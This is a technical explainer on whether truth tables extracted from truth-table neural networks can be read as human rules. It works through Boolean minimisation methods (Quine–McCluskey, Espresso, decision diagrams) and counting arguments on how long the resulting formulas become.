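# Can the truth tables extracted from neural networks be read as rules?

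## What is a neural truth table, and what would it mean to read it?

A neural network is a program made of many small units. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes a result to other units. Training sets the weights. A large network has millions of them, and a single weight on its own has no meaning that a person could put into words.

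Some researchers build neural networks in which each unit takes only a few binary inputs (0 or 1) and gives a binary output. A truth table describes such a unit completely, with one row for each combination of inputs and the resulting output. Standard procedures turn the table into a formula of ANDs, ORs and NOTs, which researchers hope people can read much as they read the conditions on an application form.

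Truth-table networks were originally designed for speed and verification rather than for people to read. *LogicNets* (2020) proposed networks of small truth tables because reconfigurable chips called FPGAs are made of small truth tables and run such networks extremely fast. *Truth-Table Net* (Benamira, Peyrin and Hooi, 2022) introduced TTnet, an image-processing network designed so that a logic solver could prove things about it, such as that a small change to a picture cannot change the answer. The 2024 conference version, *Truth Table Net* (Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues), still puts compactness and fast verification first. *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables* (Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, 2023) focused on human readers, using a method called TT-rules to turn TTnets trained on spreadsheet-like data into sets of rules. The more ambitious *How to Turn an Attention Neural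 Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* (Li, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) converts two small language models, DistilGPT2 and BERT, into circuits of simplified truth tables, and describes interpretation as reading the circuit's rules instead of the weights.

### Getting the table out of the unit

The number of inputs that a unit reads is its fan-in. A unit with fan-in n can receive only 2^n different combinations of binary values, so anyone who has the trained unit can run it on all of them and record the outputs. *LogicNets* points out that this procedure, called enumeration, works however complicated the inside of the unit is. One unit in the TT-rules paper has two layers and twenty weights, with arbitrary real numbers passing between the layers, but it has only four binary inputs, so its table has sixteen rows, only one of which ends in a 1. Enumeration involves no sampling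 or approximation, so the table agrees with the unit on every possible input.

Each extra input doubles the number of rows in the table. *Exposing Hardware Building Blocks to Machine Learning Frameworks* (2020) gives 64 rows for 6 inputs and 1,048,576 for 20. TTnet's designers mostly stay at 9 inputs or fewer, which means at most 512 rows, and go up to 16 inputs (65,536 rows) for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. An ordinary image filter with 32 input channels and a window of two by two pixels has 128 inputs, so its table would have more than 10^38 rows. Benamira and colleagues make an exact table feasible by splitting the channels into 16 groups and connecting each filter to only one group, which reduces its inputs to 8.

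When the fan-in stays large, the extracted table is no longer exact. Some of the tables that Li and colleagues need are too wide to enumerate, so they fill in only the rows that occur in their data and simplify the result with some tolerance for noise. Their better circuit for DistilGPT2 labels the emotion of 66.5% of test tweets correctly, compared with 74.7% for the network it replaces, so someone who reads that circuit is reading a different and less accurate classifier. A fully enumerated table avoids this problem, which is the strongest argument for keeping units small.

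### Literals, terms and normal forms

A literal is a variable or its negation, such as x2 or NOT x2. A term, which circuit designers often call a "cube", is a set of literals joined by AND, such as x2 AND NOT x3. A formula is in disjunctive normal form (DNF) when it is a series of terms joined by OR. Its output is 1 if any term is true.

*Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2026) has a convenient example:

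(f1 AND f2 AND f6) OR (f3 AND f4) OR f5

The formula has three terms and six literals. Each term is sufficient for a yes, so a reader can take the terms one at a time. This is much of the reason DNF appeals to people who want readable models.

Conjunctive normal form (CNF) swaps the AND and OR of DNF, so literals are joined by OR within each group and the groups are joined by AND. Every group is a requirement, and the output is false if any group fails. Any truth table can be written in either form. Logic solvers usually take CNF as input, and the papers on rules mostly print DNF.

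### A filter with four inputs

Benamira and colleagues illustrate the whole procedure on a filter that looks at a square of four black-or-white pixels. Call them x0 (top left), x1 (top right), x2 (bottom left) and x3 (bottom right). The weights are 10, −1, 3 and −5, so the filter computes

10·x0 − x1 + 3·x2 − 5·x3

and outputs 1 if the sum is greater than 0, otherwise 0. The form is typical: the units in the model that Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026), in *TT-SPARSE*, present as a successor are also weighted sums with a cut-off at zero. These are the sixteen rows.

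| x0 | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −6 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 13 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
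| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

(The paper misprints the sums for 0101, 0110 and 0111 as −5, 3 and −2. Each is off by one, but the signs are right, so the outputs stand.)

Ten rows end in 1. The laziest way to write the table as a DNF is to give each of those rows its own term of four literals, which makes forty literals. A minimisation algorithm, a procedure for finding a shorter equivalent formula, brings this down to three:

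x0 OR (x2 AND NOT x3)

The CNF is (x0 OR x2) AND (x0 OR NOT x3).

The weights show why this is right. If x0 is 1, it contributes 10, and the two negative weights can subtract at most 6, so the output is 1 whatever the other pixels are. If x0 is 0, the only positive weight left is the 3 on x2. The output is then 1 only if x2 is 1 and x3 is 0, because x3's weight of −5 would outweigh the 3. The formula omits x1 because its weight of −1 is never enough to push a sum across zero.

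The table also loses information. Changing the weights to 7, −2, 3 and −4 changes most of the sums but none of the sixteen outputs. This is useful for anyone who cares only about what the filter does, because many different sets of weights give the same formula.

### From a formula to a rule

The variables in the formula are positions in the filter's window. TTnet uses convolutional filters, which slide along the input and apply the same weights at each step. The part of the input under the window at a given step is a patch, which is a small square of pixels in an image or a run of neighbouring, named columns in tabular data.

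The TT-rules paper has a toy table with five yes-or-no columns: male, went to university, married, born in the US, born in the UK. A window of four columns fits in two places. Put the pixel filter's formula to work there, replace each variable by the name of the column under it, and two rules come out:

- male OR (married AND NOT born in the US)
- went to university OR (born in the US AND NOT born in the UK)

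One formula has produced two rules that share only their form, so the number of formulas and the number of rules can differ greatly for the same network. Papers also define "rule" differently. Benamira and colleagues use it for the whole formula at one patch, whereas in *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* each AND term is a separate rule.

Naming the variables lets us use what we know about them to simplify a rule. Nobody is born in both the US and the UK, so the last condition of the second rule is redundant. The TTnet paper makes the same point with France in place of the UK. It marks the impossible rows as don't-cares, which means their output can be set either way, and the rule shrinks to "born in the US OR went to university". The pixel version can't be shortened this way because all sixteen patterns can occur.

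### Four things "readable" can mean

In the papers on truth-table networks, "interpretable" usually has a technical sense. Soegeng and colleagues use it for rules that are global (one set covers all inputs) and exact. Those are facts about how the formula relates to the network, and a formula of ten thousand literals could satisfy both. They say as much themselves: "interpretability does not guarantee human understandability". What a human reader gets is a separate matter, and at least four different claims go under the name of readability:

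1. The formula is short.
2. A person can work out its output by hand.
3. A person can say what it is for, in terms of the task.
4. A person can predict what the whole network will do.

Older work on interpretability already makes some of these distinctions. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and go through every calculation in reasonable time. He calls it decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these terms. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured the two properties separately in a survey about mathematical formulas. Some questions were about a formula's output, and others were about how the formula behaves as one variable moves through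 a range. Lipton's simulatability applies to a whole model, however, and a single unit can be simulatable even if the model is not.

The four-pixel filter plainly passes on length and on hand calculation. It has three literals, and a child could evaluate it.

The filter is not a left-hand edge detector, although its formula makes that a plausible guess. Both terms require a lit pixel in the left column, and one also requires a dark pixel to its right. But the last row of the table shows that the output is also 1 when all four pixels are lit, and that patch has no edge. The output is 1 again for a lit top row above a dark bottom row, where the only edge is horizontal. Even a formula this short can be misread. The weights are a textbook illustration, so the filter may have no purpose, but we couldn't tell that from the formula because a filter designed for a purpose could have exactly the same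 one.

When the columns have names, a condition such as "male, or married and born outside the US" is clear. If the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, as it is for the Adult census data on which TTnet's designers tried their method, an analyst can suggest how each of the three features might relate to income. That doesn't explain why they should combine in this way. Benamira and colleagues found that some of their models had learned conditions on birth in Colombia, the Dominican Republic or Ecuador, which they read as a "ghost rule describing a Latin American". That reading is probably right, but it came from people's knowledge of geography and of what census data can stand in for, not from the Boolean formula. Many models also used a column called Statistical Weight, which records how the census sampled its population and, as they admit, gives no clear indication about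 an individual. These models lack what Lipton calls decomposability, which requires each input to make sense on its own.

Predicting the network's output is harder still. In TT-rules, each rule that holds adds its weight to a total, and the sign of the total decides the answer. Suppose a tiny network had only the two rules above, with a weight of +1 for the one about being male and −1 for the one about university, and output yes whenever the total was above zero. It would output yes only for people who satisfy the first rule and not the second. Since nobody is born in two countries, these are the people born outside the US who did not go to university and are either male or married. Neither rule contains that condition, and a reader could understand both perfectly without seeing it before doing the algebra, even with only two rules and weights of +1 and −1.

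A sum of rules gets harder to read as the number of rules grows. Lipton observes that a huge decision tree can still be quick to use, because any one case follows a single path from root to leaf. But in a sum of rules, every rule that holds changes the total, so a person generally has to check all of them, even for one case. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that simplicity is not enough, since a very large number of simple rules would stop anyone from working out the decision in their head.

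Enumeration guarantees that the table matches the unit exactly. It doesn't show whether the table has a short formula, whether that formula means anything to someone who knows the task, or whether understanding each unit is enough to understand the network. Minimisation mainly affects how long the formula is and how easily a person can calculate it by hand. Composition, in which units feed other units and hundreds of rules vote on one answer, makes it harder to see what a rule is for and to use it for prediction. The remaining question is which of these four kinds of readability survive both minimisation and composition.

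## How is a truth table compressed into a formula?

The four-pixel filter's table has ten rows that end in 1, and a formula with three literals reproduces them all. The standard way to turn rows into a formula is the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, which the philosopher Willard Quine and the engineer Edward McCluskey developed in the 1950s. *Minimization of Boolean Functions* (McCluskey, 1956) is about switching circuits for computers, telephone exchanges and machine tools. Circuit designers want short formulas because every AND and OR requires hardware. Researchers who work on truth-table networks use the designers' algorithms, and therefore also their definition of "short".

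### Quine–McCluskey on the pixel filter

Each row can be written as a string of digits, in the order x0, x1, x2, x3. The rows 0010 and 0110 both output 1 and differ only in x1, so x1 makes no difference there. A single entry, 0\*10, can stand for both rows, with the star meaning "either value". In the formula, one term of three literals, NOT x0 AND x2 AND NOT x3, replaces two terms of four literals each.

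The algorithm does this for every pair of entries that differ in exactly one place, and then does it again with the results.

| Round | Number of entries | Some of them |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 0010, 0110, 1010, 1110, 1000 |
| 1 | 15 | 0\*10, 1\*10, 100\* |
| 2 | 7 | \*\*10, 10\*\*, 11\*\* |
| 3 | 1 | 1\*\*\* |

The list grows at first because one entry can merge with several others (1010 merges with four). After each round, the algorithm discards every entry that took part in a merge, since a more general entry now covers the same rows. Two entries remain at the end, 1\*\*\*, which is the term x0, and \*\*10, which is x2 AND NOT x3.

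These surviving terms are the prime implicants. An implicant is a term that is never true on a row whose output is 0. It is prime if deleting any one of its literals would make it true on such a row.

The second step is to choose prime implicants that together cover every row ending in 1. Here, only 1\*\*\* covers the row 1000 and only \*\*10 covers the row 0010, so the formula must include both. The result is x0 OR (x2 AND NOT x3).

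A different table shows what happens when there is a real choice. Take three inputs x, y and z, and let the output be 1 unless all three are the same. Six rows end in 1. Merging gives six prime implicants, each of which covers two rows, and every row has two prime implicants that could cover it. Three terms are enough, but there are two ways to pick them:

- (x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT z) OR (z AND NOT x)
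- (y AND NOT x) OR (z AND NOT y) OR (x AND NOT z)

The two formulas are equally short and have no term in common. If a unit in a network had this table, one run of the software might print the first formula and another the second. A reader who concluded from the first formula that the unit detects "x without y" would be relying on an arbitrary choice between the two.

A program has to guess and backtrack to be sure of finding a minimum in such cases. The MIT course handout *Two-Level Boolean Minimization* works through a table with eight prime implicants, A to H, and no forced choice. Picking A leads to the cover A, C, E, G. To check that no shorter cover exists, the student has to go back, delete A and start again, which leads to B, D, F, H.

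### Where exact minimisation stops

A term can contain a variable, contain its negation or leave it out, so n inputs allow 3^n different terms. That makes 81 terms for the pixel filter, 531,441 for 12 inputs and about 43 million for 16. The worst case for merging is the table that outputs 1 on every row, because every possible term is an implicant and the algorithm works through all of them to arrive at the constant 1.

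The main obstacle is still choosing the cover, which takes far longer than merging. *DenseQMC* (Udovenko, 2023) presents a program that finds all the prime implicants of a 16-input function in about a hundredth of a second and can handle 23 inputs on a laptop. Choosing the cover is a case of the set cover problem, where the task is to pick the fewest sets that together contain every item. Set cover is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. Udovenko notes that the hard cases do come up in Boolean minimisation, so we can't assume that truth tables will be easy cases.

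In *A Scalable, Interpretable, Verifiable & Differentiable Logic Gate Convolutional Neural Network Architecture*, Benamira, Guérand and colleagues (2022) cap TTnet's fan-in at 16, citing the difficulty of minimisation. In the 2024 conference paper, Benamira and colleagues claim an optimal CNF only up to 12 inputs. From 13 to 16 inputs, they offer a "compact" one and refer to Udovenko's program. One way to reduce the computation at that size is to skip the second step and keep all the prime implicants. The formula is still correct, but it can contain redundant terms. For the three-input table above, it would have six terms instead of three.

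### Espresso

The usual alternative to exact minimisation is Espresso, a heuristic that tends to find a good answer without guaranteeing the best one. In *Multiple-Valued Logic Minimization for PLA Synthesis*, Rudell (1986) traces Espresso to work that began at IBM in 1981 and extends it in a program called Espresso-MV.

Espresso starts from any correct DNF and improves it in a loop, without listing all the prime implicants. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) describes this loop. The "expand" step deletes literals from a term so that it covers more rows, and stops before the term becomes true on a row that should output 0. The "irredundant" step drops terms whose rows the other terms already cover. At this point there may be no literal left to delete and no term left to drop, even though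 a shorter formula exists. The "reduce" step therefore adds literals to some terms, making them narrower, so that the next "expand" step can delete different ones.

The three-input table shows why the reduce step is necessary. Suppose Espresso has reached this formula:

(z AND NOT x) OR (y AND NOT x) OR (x AND NOT z) OR (x AND NOT y)

Every term is prime and needed, but the formula still has one term too many. The first two terms both cover the row 011, so Espresso can narrow the first term to NOT x AND NOT y AND z, which covers only 001. This makes the formula longer, but the narrowed term can now expand in a different direction. Removing NOT y would restore the original term, while removing NOT x gives z AND NOT y, which covers both 001 and 101. The last term is then redundant, and dropping it leaves the second of the two minimum formulas above.

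Espresso gains speed by giving up any guarantee about the number of terms or literals. The loss seems small in practice. Rudell found its results "very close to the exact minimum" wherever an exact answer was available, and lecture notes from Seoul National University describe them as often the global minimum. However, Rudell's test cases were logic arrays for chips, and a trained network's tables may behave differently.

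Espresso can also fail to finish. Ghoukasian and Kratsios gave it functions of 20 inputs with all of the roughly one million rows filled in. Each function depended on at most eight of those inputs, so at most 256 combinations mattered. Espresso had not returned an answer after three hours.

### Decision diagrams and the order of questions

A reduced ordered binary decision diagram (ROBDD), which Randal Bryant introduced in 1986, is more like a flow chart than a formula. Benamira and colleagues convert their rules into this form to display them.

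A binary decision diagram starts as a full decision tree that tests the variables in a fixed order and ends in 0 or 1. Merging identical parts of the tree and removing any test whose two branches lead to the same place makes it smaller. The pixel filter's tree shrinks to three tests. If x0 is 1, the output is 1. Otherwise, if x2 is 0, the output is 0. If x2 is 1, the output is the opposite of x3. The test of x1 drops out because its branches never differed.

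Once the order is fixed, a function has only one ROBDD, so anyone comparing two units can tell from their diagrams whether they compute the same function. This is an advantage over DNF, in which the three-input table has two minimum formulas that look unrelated. Both formulas have the same diagram.

The order can greatly affect the diagram's size. For example, suppose a function has 16 inputs, TTnet's upper limit, arranged in eight pairs (a1, b1) to (a8, b8), and outputs 1 if both members of at least one pair are 1. If the diagram takes the inputs pair by pair, it needs 16 tests. If it takes all the a's before any of the b's, it needs 510, because it must keep a separate branch for every combination of a's until it tests the b's. The DNF has the same eight two-input terms in any order.

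Finding the best order is NP-hard in general, but for a unit with nine inputs a program can try all 362,880 orders. A program may put a question first in a flow chart only to reduce the number of boxes further down, but people are likely to assume that the first question is the most important.

### And-inverter graphs and ABC

A DNF has two levels, a row of ANDs followed by one OR. Multi-level logic synthesis allows more levels, so a circuit can compute an intermediate result once and use it in many places, including in other intermediate results. The standard academic tool is ABC, by Alan Mishchenko and Espresso co-inventor Robert Brayton. Li and colleagues use ABC and another program, Yosys, to estimate how much hardware their language-model circuits would need.

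ABC stores a circuit as an and-inverter graph. Every node is an AND of two signals, and any connection can carry a NOT. There is no OR, so "a OR b" becomes NOT (NOT a AND NOT b). The pixel filter takes two nodes:

- n1 = x2 AND NOT x3
- n2 = NOT x0 AND NOT n1

The output is NOT n2.

ABC shrinks such a graph partly by never building the same node twice. If some part of the circuit already computes x2 AND NOT x3, every other part that needs it connects to the existing node. ABC also rewrites the graph piece by piece. It takes a small piece, typically with at most four inputs, computes its truth table, and looks up other ways to build the same function. It swaps in an alternative if that reduces the total number of nodes in the graph, and nodes that the circuit already contains don't add to the total.

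Sharing gates between units can save many more gates than minimising each unit separately. It also makes the result hard to read, because the best way to build one unit now depends on which gates the other units already use.

If two rules about census data both contain "male AND married", synthesis computes this part once, and a reader could call the shared signal "husband". Sharing "married AND NOT born in the US", or some combination of three earlier intermediate results, would save just as many gates, but English has no word for it. ABC isn't given the meanings of the inputs, so it can't select for signals that people have names for.

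Somebody then has to work out the names. The intermediate states in Li and colleagues' circuits have the same problem, although they come from their own conversion method rather than from ABC. In one worked example, a rule with five conditions on such states moves a crying-face emoji into another state. To explain one of the states, Li and colleagues list some word pieces that belong to it: "cry", "miss", "dep" (as in depression) and "xiety" (as in anxiety). We can guess that the state has something to do with distress, but only from these words, not from the rule's logic.

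### Rows whose output is free

All of these methods can produce shorter formulas when some rows of the table are don't-cares. Quine–McCluskey, for example, merges a don't-care row as if its output were 1, but doesn't require the final formula to cover it. Rows are marked as don't-cares for different reasons, and how far the shorter formula can be trusted depends on the reason.

**Impossible inputs.** In the birth-country example of Benamira and colleagues, x2 is "born in the US" and x3 is "born in France", and the full rule is

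went to university OR (born in the US AND NOT born in France).

The four rows with x2 = x3 = 1 can't occur. Two of them, 1011 and 1111, output 1. The other two, 0011 and 0111, output 0, and those zeros are the only reason the formula needs NOT x3. If the four rows can take either output, the entry \*\*1\* becomes an implicant, and the formula no longer needs the condition about France.

The new rule and the filter disagree on 0011 and 0111, but no real person produces those rows, so the rule still matches the filter on every input that can occur. When Benamira and colleagues applied such constraints to a whole model of the Adult census data, the number of gates fell from 2,156 to 1,475 and the accuracy stayed at 85.3%.

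The constraint holds only at this patch. At the filter's other position, x2 and x3 are "went to university" and "married", which are often true together, so the longer formula has to stay. The reader therefore has to learn two formulas for one filter. The simplified rule can also be wrong at this patch if the data violate the constraint. For example, if someone who never went to university ticks both countries by mistake, the filter outputs 0 and the simplified rule outputs 1.

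A filter's formula can be shortened when its output makes no difference to the rest of the network for some inputs. Suppose the filter's output, u, goes only to a unit that computes u AND NOT x0. Whenever x0 is 1, that unit outputs 0 whatever u is, so the filter's formula can give either value in the eight rows with x0 = 1. Engineers call these rows observability don't-cares. Using them shrinks the formula to x2 AND NOT x3. The network's answers stay the same, but the formula now describes only what the filter contributes to the next unit. It no longer describes the filter itself, which outputs 1 for every patch with a lit top-left pixel.

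A program that uses this freedom has to recheck which rows are free after each change. Suppose two units feed an OR and both output 1 on some input. Either could output 0 there without changing the result, but if the program changes both, the result becomes 0. In a network like TTnet, whose last layer adds up weighted votes, a rule's output is free only where the other votes decide the answer whatever the rule outputs, and this is hard to establish by looking at one rule at a time.

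Li and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by converting their network from the output backwards. When they reach a layer, they already know which distinctions the layers above it make, so they can merge states that the circuit above "hardly tells apart" on their data. The circuit may still distinguish these states in some cases, so merging them can change some answers.

**Rows that never came up.** A row can also be free simply because it didn't occur in the training data. Cassidy, Andronic and colleagues (2024), in *ReducedLUT*, applied this idea to networks whose tables mostly have 12 input bits, and so 4,096 rows. They ran the training set through each network, marked every row that never occurred, and let a compression program fill in those rows with whatever saved the most hardware. The accuracy on the training set can't change, since every row that the training data use keeps its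 output. On new data it can:

| Unseen rows | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Particle jets (larger network) |
|---|---|---|
| Left as trained | 95.760% | 74.906% |
| Filled in to save the most hardware | 95.750% | 74.904% |
| Filled in at random | 95.417% | 74.746% |

Accuracy falls very little when the compression program chooses the values. Cassidy and colleagues suggest Occam's razor as an explanation, meaning that values which make a table simpler also tend to be sensible guesses. But the choice does change the function. With a gentler setting, accuracy on particle jets rose to 74.907%, which could not have happened if the network had kept giving the same answers. The number of changed answers may be much larger than the change in accuracy, because a new mistake and a new correct answer cancel out.

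Ghoukasian and Kratsios measured the effect more directly, using random functions whose full tables they knew. Each function depended on at most eight of its inputs. They gave Espresso some of the rows, left the rest as don't-cares, and compared the resulting formula with the whole table. With 12 inputs and 500 of the 4,096 rows, the formula was right on 77.8% of all rows. It always matches the 500 rows it was given, so it was right on about 75% of the others, compared with 50% for random guessing. With 15 inputs and 500 rows, it was right on 65.1% of all rows. With 15 inputs and 4,000 rows, Espresso recovered the function perfectly. Eight relevant inputs have only 256 combinations, so each appears about 16 times in 4,000 rows, and the shortest formula that fits is then very likely to be the true one.

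A formula that relies on unseen rows is exact only on the inputs assumed to be possible. On any other input, its output is whatever made the formula shorter. If the formula replaces the network, as it does for Cassidy and colleagues and for Li and colleagues, the reader is still seeing the system that runs. If the original network stays in use and the formula serves as its explanation, the two can differ on the unusual cases that an auditor would want to know about. A fully enumerated unit avoids the problem as long as the formula keeps the outputs for its unseen rows.

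### What the algorithms count

Rudell wanted few terms because each term occupies one line of a programmable logic array (PLA), so the chip's area is proportional to the number of terms. A term with nine literals takes up as much room as a term with one. Quine–McCluskey can minimise either the number of terms or the number of ANDs and ORs, as the user chooses. People choose the order of an ROBDD to reduce the number of tests, and ABC reduces the number of nodes or the depth of the graph. None of these methods measures how easy the result is for a person to read.

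The three-input table shows how little the counts can tell us.

| Form | The function | Size |
|---|---|---|
| DNF | (x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT z) OR (z AND NOT x) | 3 terms, 6 literals |
| CNF | (x OR y OR z) AND (NOT x OR NOT y OR NOT z) | 2 groups, 6 literals |
| ROBDD | If x and y differ, output 1; otherwise test z against them | 5 tests |
| And-inverter graph | NOT (x AND y AND z) AND NOT (NOT x AND NOT y AND NOT z) | 5 ANDs |

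The DNF and the CNF both have six literals, so an algorithm that ranks formulas by counting literals would rate them equally. Most people could probably get from the CNF to "at least one is on and at least one is off" in a few seconds. The DNF goes from x to y to z and back to x, and it takes some work to see that it means the same thing.

Ghoukasian and Kratsios do consider human readers when choosing which operations to allow. They build their circuits from AND, OR and XOR ("one or the other but not both") because these have counterparts in ordinary English. They leave out majority votes, citing research in which people checked "more than half" more slowly and less accurately than "all" or "some". That finding raises a concern about TTnet, whose last layer is a weighted vote. Within each stage of Ghoukasian and Kratsios's method, however, Espresso still picks the terms.

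## Which tables have short formulas, and which do not?

Minimisation cut the pixel filter's formula from forty literals to three, but this was a lucky case. The formulas for most truth tables hardly shrink. A better algorithm wouldn't help, because there are far more tables than short formulas.

### Counting tables and formulas

A table with n inputs has 2^n rows, and each row can end in 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2^n) possible tables.

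| Inputs | Rows | Possible tables | Terms that over 99% of tables need in a DNF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | at least 2 |
| 6 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10^19 | at least 8 |
| 9 | 512 | about 1.3 × 10^154 | at least 51 |
| 16 | 65,536 | about 2 × 10^19,728 | more than 4,400 |

Writing out the output column of a nine-input table takes 512 bits. A formula stored on a computer is also a string of bits, and there are fewer than 2^502 strings shorter than 502 bits. Two different tables can't have the same formula, so fewer than one table in a thousand has a formula that short. The argument works for DNF, decision diagrams, English, and any other notation fixed in advance. Someone could invent a symbol for one table, but that would leave fewer short strings for the others.

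The last column of the table comes from counting DNFs in the same way. Nine inputs allow 19,683 different terms, and there are about 2^499 ways to pick fifty or fewer of them. DNFs with fifty or fewer terms can therefore represent at most one in 8,000 of the 2^512 truth tables.

The terms are usually long, too. A term with five literals covers 16 rows of a nine-input table, and it can be used only if the output is 1 in all 16. If each output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance of this is 1 in 65,536, and there are only 4,032 five-literal terms. About 94% of such tables therefore have no usable term with five literals or fewer. A typical table with nine inputs, TTnet's usual limit, needs more than 50 terms of at least six literals each, or over 300 literals in total.

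These are only lower limits. For large n, theorists know the size much more precisely. Blais and Tan (2013), in *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits*, give the standard result: almost every function needs between 1 and 1.54 times

2^n / (log n · log log n)

terms, with logarithms to base 2. The divisor is the saving from minimisation, and it grows very slowly. It is 8 for 16 inputs and still less than 12 for 32 inputs, although the number of rows has gone from 65,536 to over four billion.

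The formula doesn't work for small units. Pippenger (2001), who proved the upper limit of 1.54 in *The Shortest Disjunctive Normal Form of a Random Boolean Function*, warns there that results of this kind are unsuitable for fewer than about 20 inputs. Cook (2020), in *Minimizing random Boolean expressions*, ran Quine–McCluskey on a thousand random five-input tables and found that they needed 7.4 terms on average. The formula predicts between 11 and 17, although no five-input table needs more than 16.

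A typical table has no short formula even with more levels of logic. Pippenger compares DNFs, which have two levels, with formulas that have a third, such as an OR of ANDs of ORs. With three levels, almost every function needs about 2^n / log n literals, about as many as the hardest function. Two-level formulas are unusual in that the average function needs noticeably fewer literals than the worst one.

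Tolerating some errors, as Li and colleagues do when they simplify their tables, also doesn't help much. Blais and Tan show that a DNF for almost every function still needs on the order of 2^n / n terms, even if it is allowed to be wrong on a small fixed share of the rows.

A table with very few 1s has a DNF with few terms, since one term per 1 is always enough. Bender and Butler (1989), in *On the Size of PLA's Required to Realize Binary and Multiple-valued Functions*, studied this case for commercial logic chips, including one with 16 inputs and room for 48 terms. If 48 of the 65,536 rows end in 1 and their positions are random, we should expect only about 0.3 pairs of these rows to differ in only one input. Almost none of them can be merged, so the minimised formula lists nearly all 48 in full, with 16 literals each, and a reader would learn no more from it than from the table. Bender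 and Butler compare a chip used in this way to a memory that stores a list of patterns.

### Simple ideas with long formulas

Random tables have long formulas because they have no pattern that would shorten them, but some tables with a very simple pattern also need a long DNF.

Parity, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, is the extreme case. Changing any single input changes the output, so no two rows that end in 1 differ in only one place, and Quine–McCluskey cannot merge any of them. With nine inputs, the shortest DNF has one term for each of the 256 rows that end in 1, and each term has nine literals, for a total of 2,304. A circuit that may use XOR needs only eight gates. The first gate combines two inputs, and each later gate combines the previous result with the next input.

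No function of nine inputs has a longer minimum DNF than parity. Pippenger gives a short proof. The first eight inputs have 256 possible combinations. For each combination, the output is always 0, always 1, equal to the last input, or the opposite of the last input. Each case needs at most one term, so 256 terms are always enough.

"At least five of the nine inputs are 1" is also easy to put into English, but its shortest DNF has 126 terms and 630 literals, with one term for every way of choosing five inputs. In a row with exactly five 1s, changing any 1 to 0 leaves four and makes the output 0. A term that covers this row must therefore include all five inputs, so each of the 126 rows with exactly five 1s needs a different term.

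The function that is 1 when between three and six of its nine inputs are 1 is a standard test case for minimisation software. Sasao and Butler (2001), in *Worst and Best Irredundant Sum-of-Products Expressions*, report that it has 1,680 prime implicants and that its shortest DNF uses 84 of them. A program that stops as soon as it can't drop any term may end up with as many as 148. One program did print 148 terms, another printed 130, and a third printed 85. The length of a unit's printed formula therefore depends partly on the software used to minimise it.

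A decision diagram is much shorter for all three functions, because it only has to keep track of how many 1s it has seen.

| Nine-input function | DNF terms | DNF literals | ROBDD tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| An odd number of 1s | 256 | 2,304 | 17 |
| At least five 1s | 126 | 630 | 25 |
| Three to six 1s | 84 | 504 | 33 |
| Typical random table | over 50 | over 300 | about 130 |

Parity has the longest DNF of all but the smallest diagram in this table. The random truth table has by far the largest diagram, as we would hope if diagram size measures complexity.

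Cook's experiment shows how badly DNF length can fail as such a measure. "At least three of five" needs ten terms, but 956 of the thousand random five-input tables needed fewer. By number of terms, nearly all the random tables would count as simpler than "at least three of five".

A simple idea may therefore have a long DNF, and the obvious remedy is to allow more connectives. Ghoukasian and Kratsios allow XOR, which makes parity easy to write down. They compare XOR to the "or" in an offer of coffee or tea. The comparison works for two inputs, but a chain of XORs over nine inputs outputs 1 whenever an odd number of them are on, which is not what "or" means in an offer of nine drinks. A majority connective would make "at least five of nine" just as short, but it might not be quick to use, since people are slow to check "more than half".

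A program could also look for counting rules by checking whether the output depends only on the number of 1s. If it does, the program would print a phrase such as "at least five". This check takes little compute and would catch all three examples, but only 1,024 of the 2^512 nine-input tables have this property. If a single row changes, or one input counts slightly more than the others, the phrase no longer fits and the program must print terms again. Richer notation helps only with the patterns its designer thought of, so its usefulness in practice depends on which tables trained units have.

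### Tables that one weighted sum can produce

Some units can't produce most of these tables. The pixel filter, for example, can compute only linear threshold functions, which compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a cut-off. "At least five of nine" is one such function, with nine weights of 1 and a cut-off of 4.5.

A single threshold unit can't compute parity, even with two inputs. When both inputs are 0, the weighted sum is 0 and must not exceed the cut-off, so the cut-off can't be negative. When only one input is 1, the sum is that input's weight, so each weight must exceed the cut-off. The two weights together then exceed it too, so the unit outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, where parity requires 0.

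*Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, lists the number of linear threshold functions for each n.

| Inputs | Linear threshold functions | Share of all functions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,882 | about 1 in 35 |
| 6 | 15,028,134 | about 1 in 1.2 × 10^12 |
| 9 | about 1.4 × 10^17 | about 1 in 10^137 |

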